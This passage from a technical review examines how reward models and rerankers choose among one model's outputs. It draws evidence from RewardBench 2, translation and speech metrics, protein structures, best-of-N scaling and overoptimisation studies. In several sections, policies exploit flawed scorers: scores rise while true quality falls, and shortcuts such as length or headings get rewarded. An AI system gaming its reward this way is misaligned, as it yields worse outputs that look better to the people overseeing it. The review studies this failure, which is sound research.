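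A scorer can evidently rank models by quality without being able to choose among one model's answers. However, the cross-model pairs predicted the outcome at least as well as the same-model pairs, which goes against the idea that cross-model accuracy is generally uninformative. One likely reason is that Frick and colleagues chose twenty strong and popular models, so the source of an answer revealed less about its quality than in a pairing of GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca. The cross-model labels were also human preferences, like the Arena votes, while the same-model labels recorded only correctness. With only nine reward models, the difference between 0.71 and 0.60 means little.

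### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces pairs of answers with sets of four, one right and three wrong, so random guessing is correct 25% of the time. One of its six sections tests whether answers follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u" or ending every sentence with an emoji. In that section, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model, so that differences in general quality would not obscure which answer obeyed the instruction.

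The best scorer in their comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the right answer in 66.3% of these sets. It scored 84.6% on factual accuracy and 98.4% on staying on topic, where the answers mostly came from a mixture of models or from altered prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 61.9% on precise instructions, and Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%. An 8-billion-parameter reward model that the researchers trained on GPT-4o's judgements and existing preference data scored 44.4%. These figures do not isolate the effect of a shared generator, because checking for a forbidden letter is also a different task from checking a fact.

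For factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues isolated the effect of using a single generator. They compared sets of four answers from one model with sets drawn at random from nine models and found no clear difference in difficulty. Scores on the different versions had correlations above 0.85. This is the most direct evidence here that same-model candidates are not always harder to rank.

The result is still compatible with the shortcut explanation. The accurate and inaccurate answers came from the same mixed pool, and the researchers chose them by checking their content. If no model is nearly always the source of the accurate answer, a scorer gains little from recognising the model and loses little when all the answers share a source. In a size-labelled pair, by contrast, the source completely determines the label.

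A reward model's overall score on the benchmark also predicted how well it did at best-of-N, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Each reward model chose among 16 answers that a single model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote for each prompt in seven standard tests.

Very bad scorers can inflate such a correlation. The paper lists both results for 17 reward models, including three that the researchers deliberately trained on reversed preferences. The correlation is 0.92 for all 17 and 0.66 without those three. The generator was also fairly weak. Malik and colleagues tried stronger generators, but so many of the 16 answers these produced were correct that the choice among them was uninformative.

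The paper also describes a slight bias in reward models towards answers from the language model they were built on, or from its relatives. This bias can cause mistakes when the candidates come from different models, but it should mostly cancel out when they all come from one model, because it applies to all of them. Cross-model accuracy can therefore also understate how well a scorer ranks one model's answers.

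*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark, makes the generator's identity uninformative in a different way. Zhou and Li used seven language models to write four answers to each question in different styles, then wrote four versions of the question, each suited to exactly one answer. Because each answer is right for only one of the four versions, a scorer that only recognised the source would get 50% on pairs and 25% on sets of four. The best results among 24 reward models were 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on sets. The task was to match a style to a request, so these results provide little evidence about detecting errors.

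### Errors from stronger generators

A size-trained reranker usually has to choose among the larger model's outputs, and there is evidence that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used fifteen language models both to answer questions and to verify each other's answers. They prompted each verifier to reason about an answer and then declare it correct or incorrect, without training it on preferences or size labels.

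On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. For fairness, the comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. The two Qwen models are related and may share some mistakes, which could exaggerate the difference. However, nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The verifiers recognised correct answers well throughout, and slightly better when the generator was strong.

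For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, within-model accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95% of correct answers from both generators, its within-model accuracy would be about 82% for Llama's answers and 56% for Qwen3's. A reranker tested on the weaker model's answers could therefore perform much better in testing than in use, even if it learned no shortcut in training.

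Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models make more errors that are easy to spot, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. This suggests that a scorer trained on size labels, even if it learns to detect errors, will mostly learn to detect the smaller model's kind, because the rejected outputs in its training come from that model. The study did not test this, because its verifiers were not trained on size labels.

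The difference also affects how much selection can improve accuracy. The researchers kept the answers that GPT-4o accepted and measured how many were correct. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, this filtering cut the accuracy gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 points to 2.5 because it helped the weaker generator more. With strong generators, filtering never raised mathematics accuracy by more than about ten points, and replacing GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter verifier made little difference. Newer verifiers would probably catch more of these errors, but they would often be checking answers from newer generators.

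## The same problem in translation, speech and protein structure

Machine translation researchers have compared automatic quality scores with human judgements every year since 2007, and have found that a scorer can rank translation systems well but still be poor at choosing between two translations of the same sentence. Similar results exist for summaries and synthetic speech. These scorers, usually called metrics, learn from human ratings or apply a fixed formula, so they are again only indirect evidence about rerankers trained on size labels. But they help separate three reasons why scorers do worse on close candidates: the candidates differ less in quality, people's ratings of them are less reliable, and the scorer may have learned which systems usually do well.

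### System-level and segment-level agreement

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, tests metrics on translations from many systems. System-level agreement measures whether a metric's average scores rank the systems in the same order as average human ratings. Segment-level agreement compares scores and ratings for individual passages, usually a sentence or a paragraph long. Best-of-N depends on segment-level agreement, and only on comparisons between outputs for the same prompt.

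Averaging makes system-level agreement much easier to achieve. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a metric that labels each output as adequate or inadequate and is right 70% of the time. If 60% of one system's outputs are adequate and 50% of another's, the metric will label about 54% and 50% as adequate. With 1,000 outputs from each system, it can reliably detect a true difference of about 11 points, and with 50,000, a difference of 1.5 points. But given one adequate and one inadequate output, the same metric picks the adequate one only 70% of the time, counting ties as half, however many other outputs it has scored.

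The calculation assumes that the metric makes the same kinds of error equally often on both systems. If the metric's errors favour one system's style, a larger sample will not remove the bias.

The metrics that best rank translation systems can differ from those that best compare translations of the same passage. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each pair. Metrics based on large language models were best at ranking the systems. Three older metrics, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, were best at comparing translations of the same passage. These measure how closely a translation resembles one written by a person, and none of them was trained on quality ratings. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis.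 One possible reason is that several of the metrics based on language models did not use the human translation.

A few very bad systems can also make a metric look reliable. On WMT's 2019 data, YiSi-2, which compares a translation with its source text, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 English–German systems. When Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, removed two systems that were much worse than the rest, the correlation fell to −0.01. YiSi-2 had separated the two bad systems from the others but ranked the remaining 20 no better than chance. The removal also made the differences between metrics much larger, because the correlation fell less for BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation (0.97 to 0.81), and for ESIM, a trained metric (0.99 to 0.93).

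Outliers can also lower a metric's correlation with human judgments. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one bad system, and removing that system changed the correlation from −0.77 to 0.13.

The WMT organisers noticed in 2019 that correlations between metrics and human judgements often fell towards zero when they kept only the best systems. Mathur and colleagues warn against concluding that metrics fail on strong systems, because correlations over so few systems are unstable. For German–English, BLEU agreed perfectly with people on the order of the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation for the top four was −1, even though the two groups share three systems.

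### A narrower range of quality

Comparisons of individual translations provide much more data. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) uses English–German translations in which professional annotators marked the errors. Each minor error subtracts one point from a translation's score, and each major error subtracts five. The table gives the rank correlation between each of four metrics and these human scores. The first column pools all the translations, the second compares only translations of the same source, and the third does the same but only where none of them has a major error. The samples are the same size in all three columns.

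| Metric | Pooled | Same source | Same source, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| COMET | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| BLEU | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The three stronger metrics lose agreement at both steps. The first loss resembles the one Landesberg found with GPT-5, whose scores agreed with the reference scores partly because some prompts got better answers than others. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that training contributes to this loss, since most metrics are trained to score one translation at a time, not to compare two. BLEU improves at the first step, probably because it was designed to compare translations of the same text.

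Ties explain part of the second loss. Suppose three translations of a sentence have no errors and a fourth has a minor one. A metric that puts the fourth last but gives the other three slightly different scores has a rank correlation of only 0.77 with the human scores, even though its top choice has no errors. The low figures in the last column therefore make these metrics look worse at choosing a translation than they would be. The candidates also came from different translation systems, so even the last column does not measure accuracy on candidates from a single model.

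Research on summarisation has examined whether metrics struggle with good outputs in particular or with similar outputs in general. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, compared five metrics with each other instead of with human judgements. On summaries from competitions in 2008 and 2009, the rank correlations between pairs of metrics ranged from 0.46 to 0.89. On better summaries produced by an optimisation algorithm, they ranged from −0.27 to 0.28. Some pairs tended to rank the better summaries in opposite orders, so at least some of the metrics must have been poor guides to their quality. Peyrard argued that a narrower range of scores did not explain the weaker agreement, because the better summaries covered 38% of the full range and the competition summaries 35%.

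Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, divided the range for each document into thirds and found instead that metrics disagreed about summaries of similar quality, whether those summaries were good or bad. On the same competition topics, BERTScore and ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.57 over the full range, but 0.09 in the bottom third, 0.21 in the middle and 0.29 at the top.

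Both studies probably overstate the disagreement because of how they selected summaries. Bhandari and colleagues sorted summaries by their average score across the metrics, and among those with nearly the same average, one that does better on one metric must do worse on another. Peyrard used an algorithm that optimised one metric at a time, and counted a summary as good if it beat a standard baseline on any of them. This favours summaries on which the metrics disagree.

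Speech researchers have run a test designed for this problem. Developers train scorers to predict the mean opinion score (MOS), a common measure of synthetic speech that averages listeners' ratings from 1 to 5. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams could train on existing ratings of 187 speech systems, but had to predict new ratings for only the best 46 and the best 23. The organisers had in mind a researcher whose new system is probably better than all earlier ones. The table gives rank correlations with listeners' ratings, first for whole systems and then for single recordings.

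| Predictor | Best 46 systems | Best 23 systems | Recordings, best 46 | Recordings, best 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Median of seven teams | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Team T05 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Team T06 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The baseline and four of the seven teams ranked the best 23 systems clearly less well than the best 46. But two teams did better on the smaller group, and T06 reached a correlation of 0.95. The best correlation in the main contest of the first VoiceMOS Challenge, in 2022, was 0.94 across the full range of quality. A narrow range therefore makes ranking harder for most scorers, but not impossible.

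T06 combined a trained predictor with a search for similar recordings that listeners had already rated. This may have worked unusually well because the test recordings came from the same collection as the training data and only the ratings were new. T05 ran its own listening test on the better half of the systems and trained on the results. Even these two teams' predictions agreed with listeners' ratings much less on single recordings than on systems, and those recordings still came from many systems.

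### Less reliable labels for close candidates

Part of the apparent failure on close candidates can come from the people who rate them. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, collected the new ratings that the contest used. They played the same recordings to new listeners, in progressively smaller groups of the best systems. In the original test, listeners rated samples from all 187 systems, and only 2 of the 55 pairs among the top 11 differed significantly. When new listeners heard only those 11 systems, 25 of the pairs did.

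The number of ratings per system rose only from 304 to 384, so a larger sample is unlikely to explain most of the change. Listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever they hear. In the original test, nobody gave any of the top 11 systems the lowest rating, but many listeners in the new test did, and one system's average dropped by 1.28 points. When listeners heard only good systems, their ratings showed the differences between those systems more clearly.

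The order also changed. Among the top 11 systems, five of which were recordings of real people, the rank correlation between the original and new ratings was 0.31 for systems and 0.16 for single recordings. A scorer that reproduced the original ratings perfectly would therefore have seemed poor at ranking the best systems when judged against the new ratings.

Unreliable labels explain at most part of the weak results in the speech contest. T06's correlation of 0.95 shows that the new ratings of the best 23 systems were consistent enough to predict. *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025), a review of these contests, reports that the teams' overall performance was well below that of the original labels. If this means that the original ratings predicted the new ones better than most teams' scorers did, those scorers missed differences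 that listeners could hear.

The WMT translations probably have a similar labelling problem, since annotators scored each translation separately. Agrawal and colleagues note that the scores might change if annotators compared several translations at once. The plans for WMT26 (2026) included contrastive annotation and a task in which metrics only had to identify translations with no errors. Comparing outputs directly should give better labels for pairs from the same model, where separate ratings may be too coarse to record the differences.

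### Recognising the system

A narrow range of candidate quality and unreliable labels affect every scorer to some degree. Learning to recognise which system produced a candidate is a fault of the particular scorer, and there is less evidence of it in these fields.

GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to find errors in a translation, held up best on the high-quality translations in the table above. But it often found no errors in GPT-4 translations where human annotators had marked some. This leniency would favour GPT-4 in a pool from several systems. It can also hurt selection when all the candidates come from GPT-4, because the metric can give flawed and flawless translations the same perfect score and then cannot choose between them.

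WMT has also tested "sentinel" metrics, from which researchers deliberately withheld information. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes three, all trained on human ratings from earlier WMT contests. One receives only the source text, one only the human reference translation, and one only the translation being scored.

The source-only metric gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it cannot help choose among them. It ranked 25th under three of the four measures of segment-level agreement in the comparison, but 13th under the fourth. Such a metric can score well only under a measure that compares translations of different passages, because predicting which passages are hard to translate is enough to do well on those comparisons.

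The translation-only metric ranked between 6th and 16th, depending on the measure, although it cannot check whether a translation has the right meaning. It may have learned to recognise fluent writing, which is part of quality, or the habits of systems that usually translate well. The rankings do not show which it learned, but testing the metric on several translations from one system could help.

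The speech contests give mixed evidence on whether predictors memorise how good each system is. In 2022, predictors did worse on systems missing from their training data. They may have partly memorised the quality of the systems they trained on, or the unfamiliar systems may have sounded different. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that the systems the teams misranked most had all appeared in the training data. Many were an older type that joins fragments of recorded speech.

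### Protein structures from a single predictor

Protein structure prediction is closer to best-of-N. A program such as AlphaFold3 can generate many candidate structures for the same group of proteins and give each a confidence score. Researchers then keep the candidate with the highest confidence. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports results for 18 protein complexes from CASP16, the 2024 round of a recurring blind test of structure prediction. Each program generated 25 structures per complex. The table compares the average accuracy of these structures with the accuracy of the one with the highest confidence, on scales where 1 is a perfect match.

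| Measure | AlphaFold3, average | AlphaFold3, chosen | ESMFold2, average | ESMFold2, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape (TM-score) | 0.802 | 0.838 | 0.693 | 0.752 |
| Fit between proteins (DockQ) | 0.478 | 0.511 | 0.405 | 0.450 |
| Contacts between proteins (ICS) | 0.513 | 0.512 | 0.475 | 0.502 |

Choosing by confidence improved all three measures for ESMFold2 but only two for AlphaFold3, whose chosen structures were no more accurate than average on which parts of the proteins touch. With 18 complexes, the difference between the two programs may be due to chance.

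AlphaFold3's result on contacts may have arisen because the candidates differed too little in their contacts, or because the confidence score doesn't track contact accuracy. A bias towards another generator's outputs can't explain it, because every candidate came from AlphaFold3. Inconsistent human ratings can't explain it either, because CASP compares predictions with structures determined by experiment. The gains on the other measures show that a scorer can choose usefully among one generator's outputs, although this score was the generator's own estimate of its accuracy and wasn't learned from size labels.

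*PSBench* (2025) contains a much larger set of candidates. A single pipeline, MULTICOM4, produced its 1,009,050 structures for 36 complexes during CASP16, with between 712 and 78,410 per complex. A scorer ranking submissions from many research groups could exploit differences between the groups, but those differences are absent when all the candidates come from one pipeline.

MULTICOM4 uses both AlphaFold3 and an older program, AlphaFold2-Multimer, so its pool doesn't test selection within a single generator. The data include a confidence score that only AlphaFold3's structures have, so a scorer trained on all the supplied features could identify the program from whether that score is present. A single-generator test would have to rank AlphaFold3's structures separately.

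## What happens when selection gets stronger

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that one of them is good, but also that the scorer overrates one of them. A weak scorer may do no better than random choice when there are a few candidates, and it can do much worse when there are hundreds, because the result then depends almost entirely on the outputs it scores highest.

### An example in which selection does harm

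In the earlier example with four possible outputs, the output with the highest score was correct, so best-of-N mostly wasted samples. Different probabilities can put a wrong output on top:

| Output | p_L | p_S | p_L / p_S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: wrong and elaborate | 0.30 | 0.04 | 7.50 | 2.01 |
| B: correct and elaborate | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| A: correct and plain | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
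| C: wrong and plain | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.16 | −1.81 |

On cross-model pairs, this scorer looks about as good as the earlier one. It scores the larger model's output higher 81% of the time, and it picks the correct output in 76% of pairs with one correct and one wrong output. But when both outputs come from the larger model, L, it picks the correct one in only 25% of pairs with one correct and one wrong output, because L's most common mistake, D, scores higher than both correct outputs.

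Best-of-N returns a correct output only if no candidate is D and at least one is not C. The probability of this is 0.7ᴺ − 0.1ᴺ for L and 0.96ᴺ − 0.61ᴺ for the smaller model S.

| Candidates | Accuracy, larger model | Accuracy, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 35% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% |
| 4 | 24% | 71% |
| 8 | 6% | 70% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 52% |
| 64 | under 0.1% | 7% |

Every extra candidate makes the result worse for the larger model. Selection helps the smaller model at first, because the scorer is right on 94% of S's correct–wrong pairs, and accuracy peaks at 73% with six candidates. But each sample has a 4% chance of being D, and the scorer picks D whenever it appears. Accuracy is therefore lower with 26 or more candidates than with a single sample.

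### Why small and large N can differ

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, trace the early and late parts of such curves to different properties of the scorer. The early part depends on within-model accuracy. If a single sample is correct with probability p, two samples are both correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). With a within-model accuracy of a, going from one candidate to two therefore changes the accuracy of the result by

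p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

This is a gain if a is above one half and a loss if a is below one half. For L in the example, the change is 0.6 × 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.12, or −12 points.

A reranker picks a correct answer when the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring wrong one, so with many candidates only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter. As the number of candidates grows, accuracy can keep rising, keep falling, fall and then recover, or rise and then fall.

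The last pattern occurs with normally distributed scores if correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

N = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this is about 7 candidates. If the second standard deviation is 1.25, it is about 3,000. A test with 16 candidates would reveal the problem in the first case but not in the second.

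Yano and colleagues tested six public reward models on 2,878 problem-generator pairs, with 10,000 answers per pair. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some settings accuracy fell as N grew. Real scores are only approximately normal, so the formula is a rough guide to where the decline begins.

With some weak scorers, extra samples eventually waste computation but do not lower accuracy. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses a scorer that only accepts or rejects each answer. As N grows, at least one candidate is almost certain to be accepted, and the accuracy of best-of-N levels off at the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the scorer accepts 70% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Accuracy is then 65% with two candidates and 67% with four,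 and it never exceeds 68%. Accuracy does not fall with more samples because the scorer cannot rank one accepted answer above another.

In *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), reward models chose among one generator's answers to mathematics problems. As the number of samples grew, the reward models more often replaced a correct choice with a wrong one. The highest-scoring wrong answer was usually one the generator had given fewer than five times. The paper attributes this to the reward models having seen few such answers in training. Part of the pattern may arise simply because many different wrong answers are possible and most of them are rare.

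Rare outputs are a particular risk for a scorer trained on size labels. The density ratio is highest for outputs that the smaller model almost never writes, and the training data contain few examples of them from the smaller model, so their scores are hard to estimate.

### How far best-of-N moves the outputs

Best-of-N can make any particular output at most N times as likely, because the output has to be among the N candidates to win. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected outputs and ordinary samples has a tighter limit:

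divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The derivation replaces each output's score with its percentile u among the generator's outputs, from 0 to 1. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. For the best of N, its density is N × uᴺ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of this density's logarithm, log N + (N − 1) log u, over the selected outputs. The average of log u is −1/N, which gives the formula. The formula is exact if scores never tie, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that it is otherwise an upper bound.

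The limit is 0.19 nats for two candidates, 0.64 for four, 1.8 for sixteen and 5.9 for a thousand. These are small compared with the roughly 150 nats between a large and a small model over a 256-token passage, but a small divergence can still greatly reduce accuracy. In the example, best-of-4 moves L's outputs by only 0.56 nats, and accuracy falls from 60% to 24%.

A scorer can also be accurate on a generator's typical outputs but inaccurate on the ones that best-of-N selects, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) grouped programs with similar scores and measured how well the scores predicted each group's actual quality. The R², or share of variance explained, was 0.886 for all samples but 0.454 for best-of-N choices. The chosen programs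 all have high scores, and this restricted range could explain much of the drop. The experiments also found that very high and very low scores were more reliable than middling ones, so selecting the top scores does not always mean selecting the least reliable ones.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when stronger selection or training keeps raising a scorer's ratings while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its ratings the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, each pair from the same policy (the model that generates the outputs). They then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels.

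When the smaller reward models chose among N outputs, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Because divergence grows with the logarithm of N, the gain can decline very slowly as N increases. If it peaked at 100 candidates, it would not disappear until about five million. However, these reward models learned from quality labels on same-model pairs, whereas the example shows that a size-trained scorer can do harm with only two candidates.

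Gao and colleagues distinguish noise in the scores from failures outside the training data. If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, quality rises less than the score does, but stronger selection still improves it on average. A decline in quality needs another cause, such as a relationship that held in training but later fails. Their example is a reward model that learns to reward length because longer answers were better in its training data, and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping.

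More training data postpones the peak, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the allowed divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, the data cannot support further gains.

They tested the prediction about data using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and best-of-N with up to 8,192 candidates. As M grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gain each reward model achieved rose roughly with √log M, as predicted, although log M without the square root fitted almost as well in some tests. However, their comparisons gave direct information about quality, whereas more size labels would only improve the estimate of the density ratio.

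### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy gives each output a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(score / λ)

In the example, with an ideal size-trained scorer, training from the smaller model with λ = 1 produces exactly the larger model's distribution, and accuracy rises from 35% to 60%. With λ = 0.5, the policy overshoots the larger model and accuracy falls to 33%. Training from the larger model lowers accuracy from 60% to 33% with λ = 1 and to 12% with λ = 0.5. In each case, the policy writes D more often.

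Reinforcement learning can also move a policy outside the scorer's training data, because it repeatedly samples from the updated policy and small shifts accumulate. If headings raise the score, the policy learns to use more of them than either of the original models did. The scorer has no training examples of such outputs, so it may keep rewarding headings long after they start to make the answers worse.

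Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N did for the same improvement. Penalizing this divergence did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, and its effect was similar to stopping training early. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

The gains from stronger selection also do not carry over fully to a trained policy. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), reinforcement learning produced much smaller gains than best-of-N with the same reward model. As training continued, rewards kept rising but benchmark results improved only marginally. Curci and colleagues' DPO experiments showed a similar gap between fitting size labels and improving on benchmarks.

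### Accurate scorers that teach slowly

Best-of-N depends only on how the scores rank the candidates, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores. If the policy's likely outputs all receive nearly the same score, training does little to favour one over another.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance can make learning very slow, however accurate the reward model is. Reward variance is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to one policy's outputs for the same prompt. The time needed to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to this variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold reduction in variance makes the lower bound ten times as long. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for training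 one policy may work poorly for another.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy using several reward models, treating the scores of another reward model as the true reward. One of the reward models used for training had perfect accuracy, but they had compressed the differences between its scores without changing their order. The policy improved more slowly with this model than with reward models that correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs.

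The advantage of high variance can be temporary. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under less accurate reward models, and it sometimes fell. Reward models that were accurate on other models' outputs but not on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

A size-trained scorer could fail in either of two ways. If its scores mostly reflect habits that all of the policy's outputs share, those outputs will get similar scores and training will be slow. If its scores reflect habits that vary between outputs, training may be fast but reinforce those habits. Many training methods divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, as Hou and colleagues did. This magnifies small differences in score, whether they come from real differences in quality, noise, or shortcuts.

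### Held-out accuracy and policy training

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) compared reward models' accuracy on held-out examples with their usefulness in training. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a verdict instead of producing a score. Some of those in the study reasoned before answering, and others gave only the answer. All learned to reproduce the preferences of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which had learned from Reddit votes on human-written stories.

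The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did on held-out pairs of human-written stories, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds of judge to train story-writing policies. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge chose one, and DPO trained the policy to prefer it. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average difference was 126 Elo points, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%.

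Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a judge. The accuracy of one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy when used for training.

Another run shows overoptimisation directly. Between steps 320 and 460, a policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Based on the gold ratings, the step-320 policy would beat the step-460 policy about 85% of the time.

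These results fit the distinction between cross-model and within-model accuracy. The held-out test compared stories by different people, whereas training required choices between two stories from one policy. But the study does not establish this as the cause, because the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as answer format, and the policy's stories changed during training.

The gold judge may also have favoured the answer-only judges, since it was an answer-only model from the same family. When a different language model compared the best policies in two of the eight settings, it preferred those trained by answer-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage. Policies with high gold ratings could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy began with the same line.

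## When training across models does help selection within one

A scorer trained to tell models apart can still help choose among one model's outputs. ALMoST's scorer seems to have done so with candidates from generator A. The density ratio gives little reason to expect this, because generator A's outputs won every comparison in training. Several later projects improved language models with size-labelled pairs, but did not train a reranker on the pairs.

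### ALMoST's best-of-4

Kim and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the best-of-4 dialogues described earlier, and another on dialogues for which generator A wrote only one version of each reply. GPT-4 then compared each copy with Alpaca-7B on the same 80 questions it had used to judge the generators. The copy trained on selected replies won 54.3% of its comparisons, and the other won 40.0%.

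With so few questions, the 14-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 11 to 15 points. Selection probably helped, but how much is uncertain. On a separate test of choosing the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses, the copies scored 67.8% and 66.0%, a difference of four questions out of 221.

Reinforcement learning with the same scorer also seems to have helped. People preferred the model after this training in 37.5% of comparisons, preferred the model before it in about 26%, and called the rest ties.

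Kim and colleagues also tested the scorer on comparisons that Anthropic had collected from people while building an early assistant. The table shows how often different selection methods agreed with those people.

| Way of choosing | Agreement |
|---|---|
| ALMoST scorer without the rule-based filter | 55.5% |
| Always the longer reply | 59.4% |
| ALMoST scorer without the StackExchange filter | 63.3% |
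| Reward model trained on StackExchange alone | 63.7% |
| ALMoST scorer | 65.2% |
| Reward model trained on 11,738 of Anthropic's comparisons | 65.2% |
| Reward model trained on 43,835 of Anthropic's comparisons | 71.8% |

The ALMoST scorer did as well as a reward model trained on nearly 12,000 human comparisons from the same collection. But when it was trained on the ranking of generators without the rule-based filter, which removes evasive winners and many short ones, it did worse than a rule that always picks the longer reply. Kim and colleagues did not repeat the best-of-4 experiment with an unfiltered scorer, so either the ranking or the filters could account for the gain.

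They also did not report the scorer's within-model accuracy on generator A's replies. The benefit appeared only after a smaller model had learned from thousands of selected replies. Some of it may come from length, since Geng and colleagues point out that language-model judges tend to favour longer responses. The experiment used only four candidates per reply, so it could not reveal the failures that appear when a scorer chooses among hundreds.

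### Learning from the gap between two weak models

Geng and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that a model can learn something useful from size labels. They propose that a model can learn from the difference between two outputs even when both are worse than its own.

They first tested this on an artificial measure of quality, the number of bold headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.9 headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised the average to 81. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and using pairs in which both responses had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

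A second experiment used real differences in quality. Geng and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family answer 50,000 prompts, then trained the larger model to prefer its own answers over the smaller model's. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The score fell to 63.2 when they reversed the labels and to 62.7 when they trained the model only to imitate its own answers. The gain is small, but the training data contained no answers better than those the larger model could already write.

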